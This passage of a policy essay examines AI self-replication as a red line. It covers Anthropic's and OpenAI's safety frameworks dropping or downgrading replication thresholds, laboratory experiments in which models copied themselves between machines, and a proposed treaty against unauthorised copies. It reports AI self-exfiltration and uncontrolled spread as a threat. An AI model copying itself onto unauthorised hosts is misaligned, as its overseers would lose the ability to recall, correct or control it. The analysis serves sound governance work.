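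By May 2025 the checkpoint tested whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) mentions autonomous replication only as an example of other abilities that might deserve similar attention. The February 2026 version has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems in sensitive positions, and one for automated research. The July 2026 version still has none for replication.

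In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave general reasons, none of them specific to replication. It had found fixed capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it expected, because a model could come close to a threshold without anyone being able to tell whether it had crossed it. It also said that government action had been slow and that some of the strongest safeguards were probably beyond what any single company could do alone. Anthropic argued in the policy that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

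These are serious objections to a line based on ability, especially one that a company adopts alone. They have less force against a joint ban on unauthorised copies, because whether a copy is running on a hacked server is usually much clearer than whether a model's skills have passed a certain level. Anthropic says it would delay development in some circumstances, for example if it had strong evidence that all its leading competitors had strong safety measures that it had yet to match. A treaty could build on that kind of conditional cooperation.

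Anthropic still studies the risk. Its risk report on the Mythos Preview model includes a section on "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", meaning that the model copies itself out and then acts on its own. But reaching a set level of this ability no longer leads automatically to a set response.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties the company's strictest rules to "tracked" abilities, which must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI had previously treated replication as part of a broader category called model autonomy. In April 2025, it split up that category, kept self-improvement as a tracked ability, and moved replication to a research category because the threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature".

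The Palisade and Toronto experiments have since supplied some of the missing evidence. They made self-copying easier to measure and showed a plausible route from one machine to the next. Severity is harder to establish, because OpenAI's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Dario Amodei's estimate for a persistent botnet would meet that threshold, but it is a warning rather than a measurement. Whether the harm could be remedied depends on whether the copies could be recalled, which no experiment has tested.

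OpenAI's definition of the research category also leaves out replication that relies on a tracked ability. An agent that spreads by breaking into well-defended machines would fall under cybersecurity, a tracked category that can still hold up a release. The downgrade therefore matters most for agents that rent their hosts or take over poorly protected ones.

A later episode shows how a company can apply its own line under pressure. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a model with critical cyber abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Some work on Astra continued under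 new security requirements, but much of the rest stayed paused.

The line clearly changed what OpenAI did, at considerable cost. But OpenAI also drew the line, judged whether the model had crossed it and decided which safeguards were good enough. An outside inspector would make such a line more credible, particularly to competitors deciding whether to follow it.

### A line already crossed in the laboratory

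If the red line is the ability to self-copy, several models have crossed it, starting with those in the Fudan tests of 2024. No government stopped the development of such models, and anyone can still download some of them. A developer could reasonably ask why it should respect a line others have crossed without consequences.

When the Fudan result came up in the discussion of the Call, Segerie, one of its lead organisers, wrote that it showed self-replication was possible in principle, but that current systems were not yet able to do it "at full scale on the internet". The distinction still holds for the self-copying experiments of 2026, because the researchers controlled all the machines. The hard thing to undo would be an uncontrolled population of copies, which no test has created.

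This reply defends a line at the first unauthorised copy better than it defends the published wording. Someone who signed up to a ban on systems able to copy themselves cannot now say that the ban only concerned uncontrolled populations. A bright line is supposed to stop people from moving the limit after models have crossed it, and moving it once invites people to move it again. After a real escape, a developer could argue that ten copies were not a population, or that a population of a thousand was still recallable.

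Negotiators could limit this by admitting that the old line failed as a prohibition and by settling the details of the new one before anybody crosses it. They would have to define an authorised host, decide who investigates and what penalty a violator faces, and specify that even a brief, harmless escape counts as a violation. If engineers find a single stray copy and delete it the same afternoon, it may have done no harm, but other developers still need to know how it got out.

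The rule also has to cover what happens after the first unauthorised copy, because the copying can still be reversed at that point. Defenders who find the copy early may have to clean only a few machines. A rule that treated the first copy as irreversible would encourage people to give up when removal was easiest.
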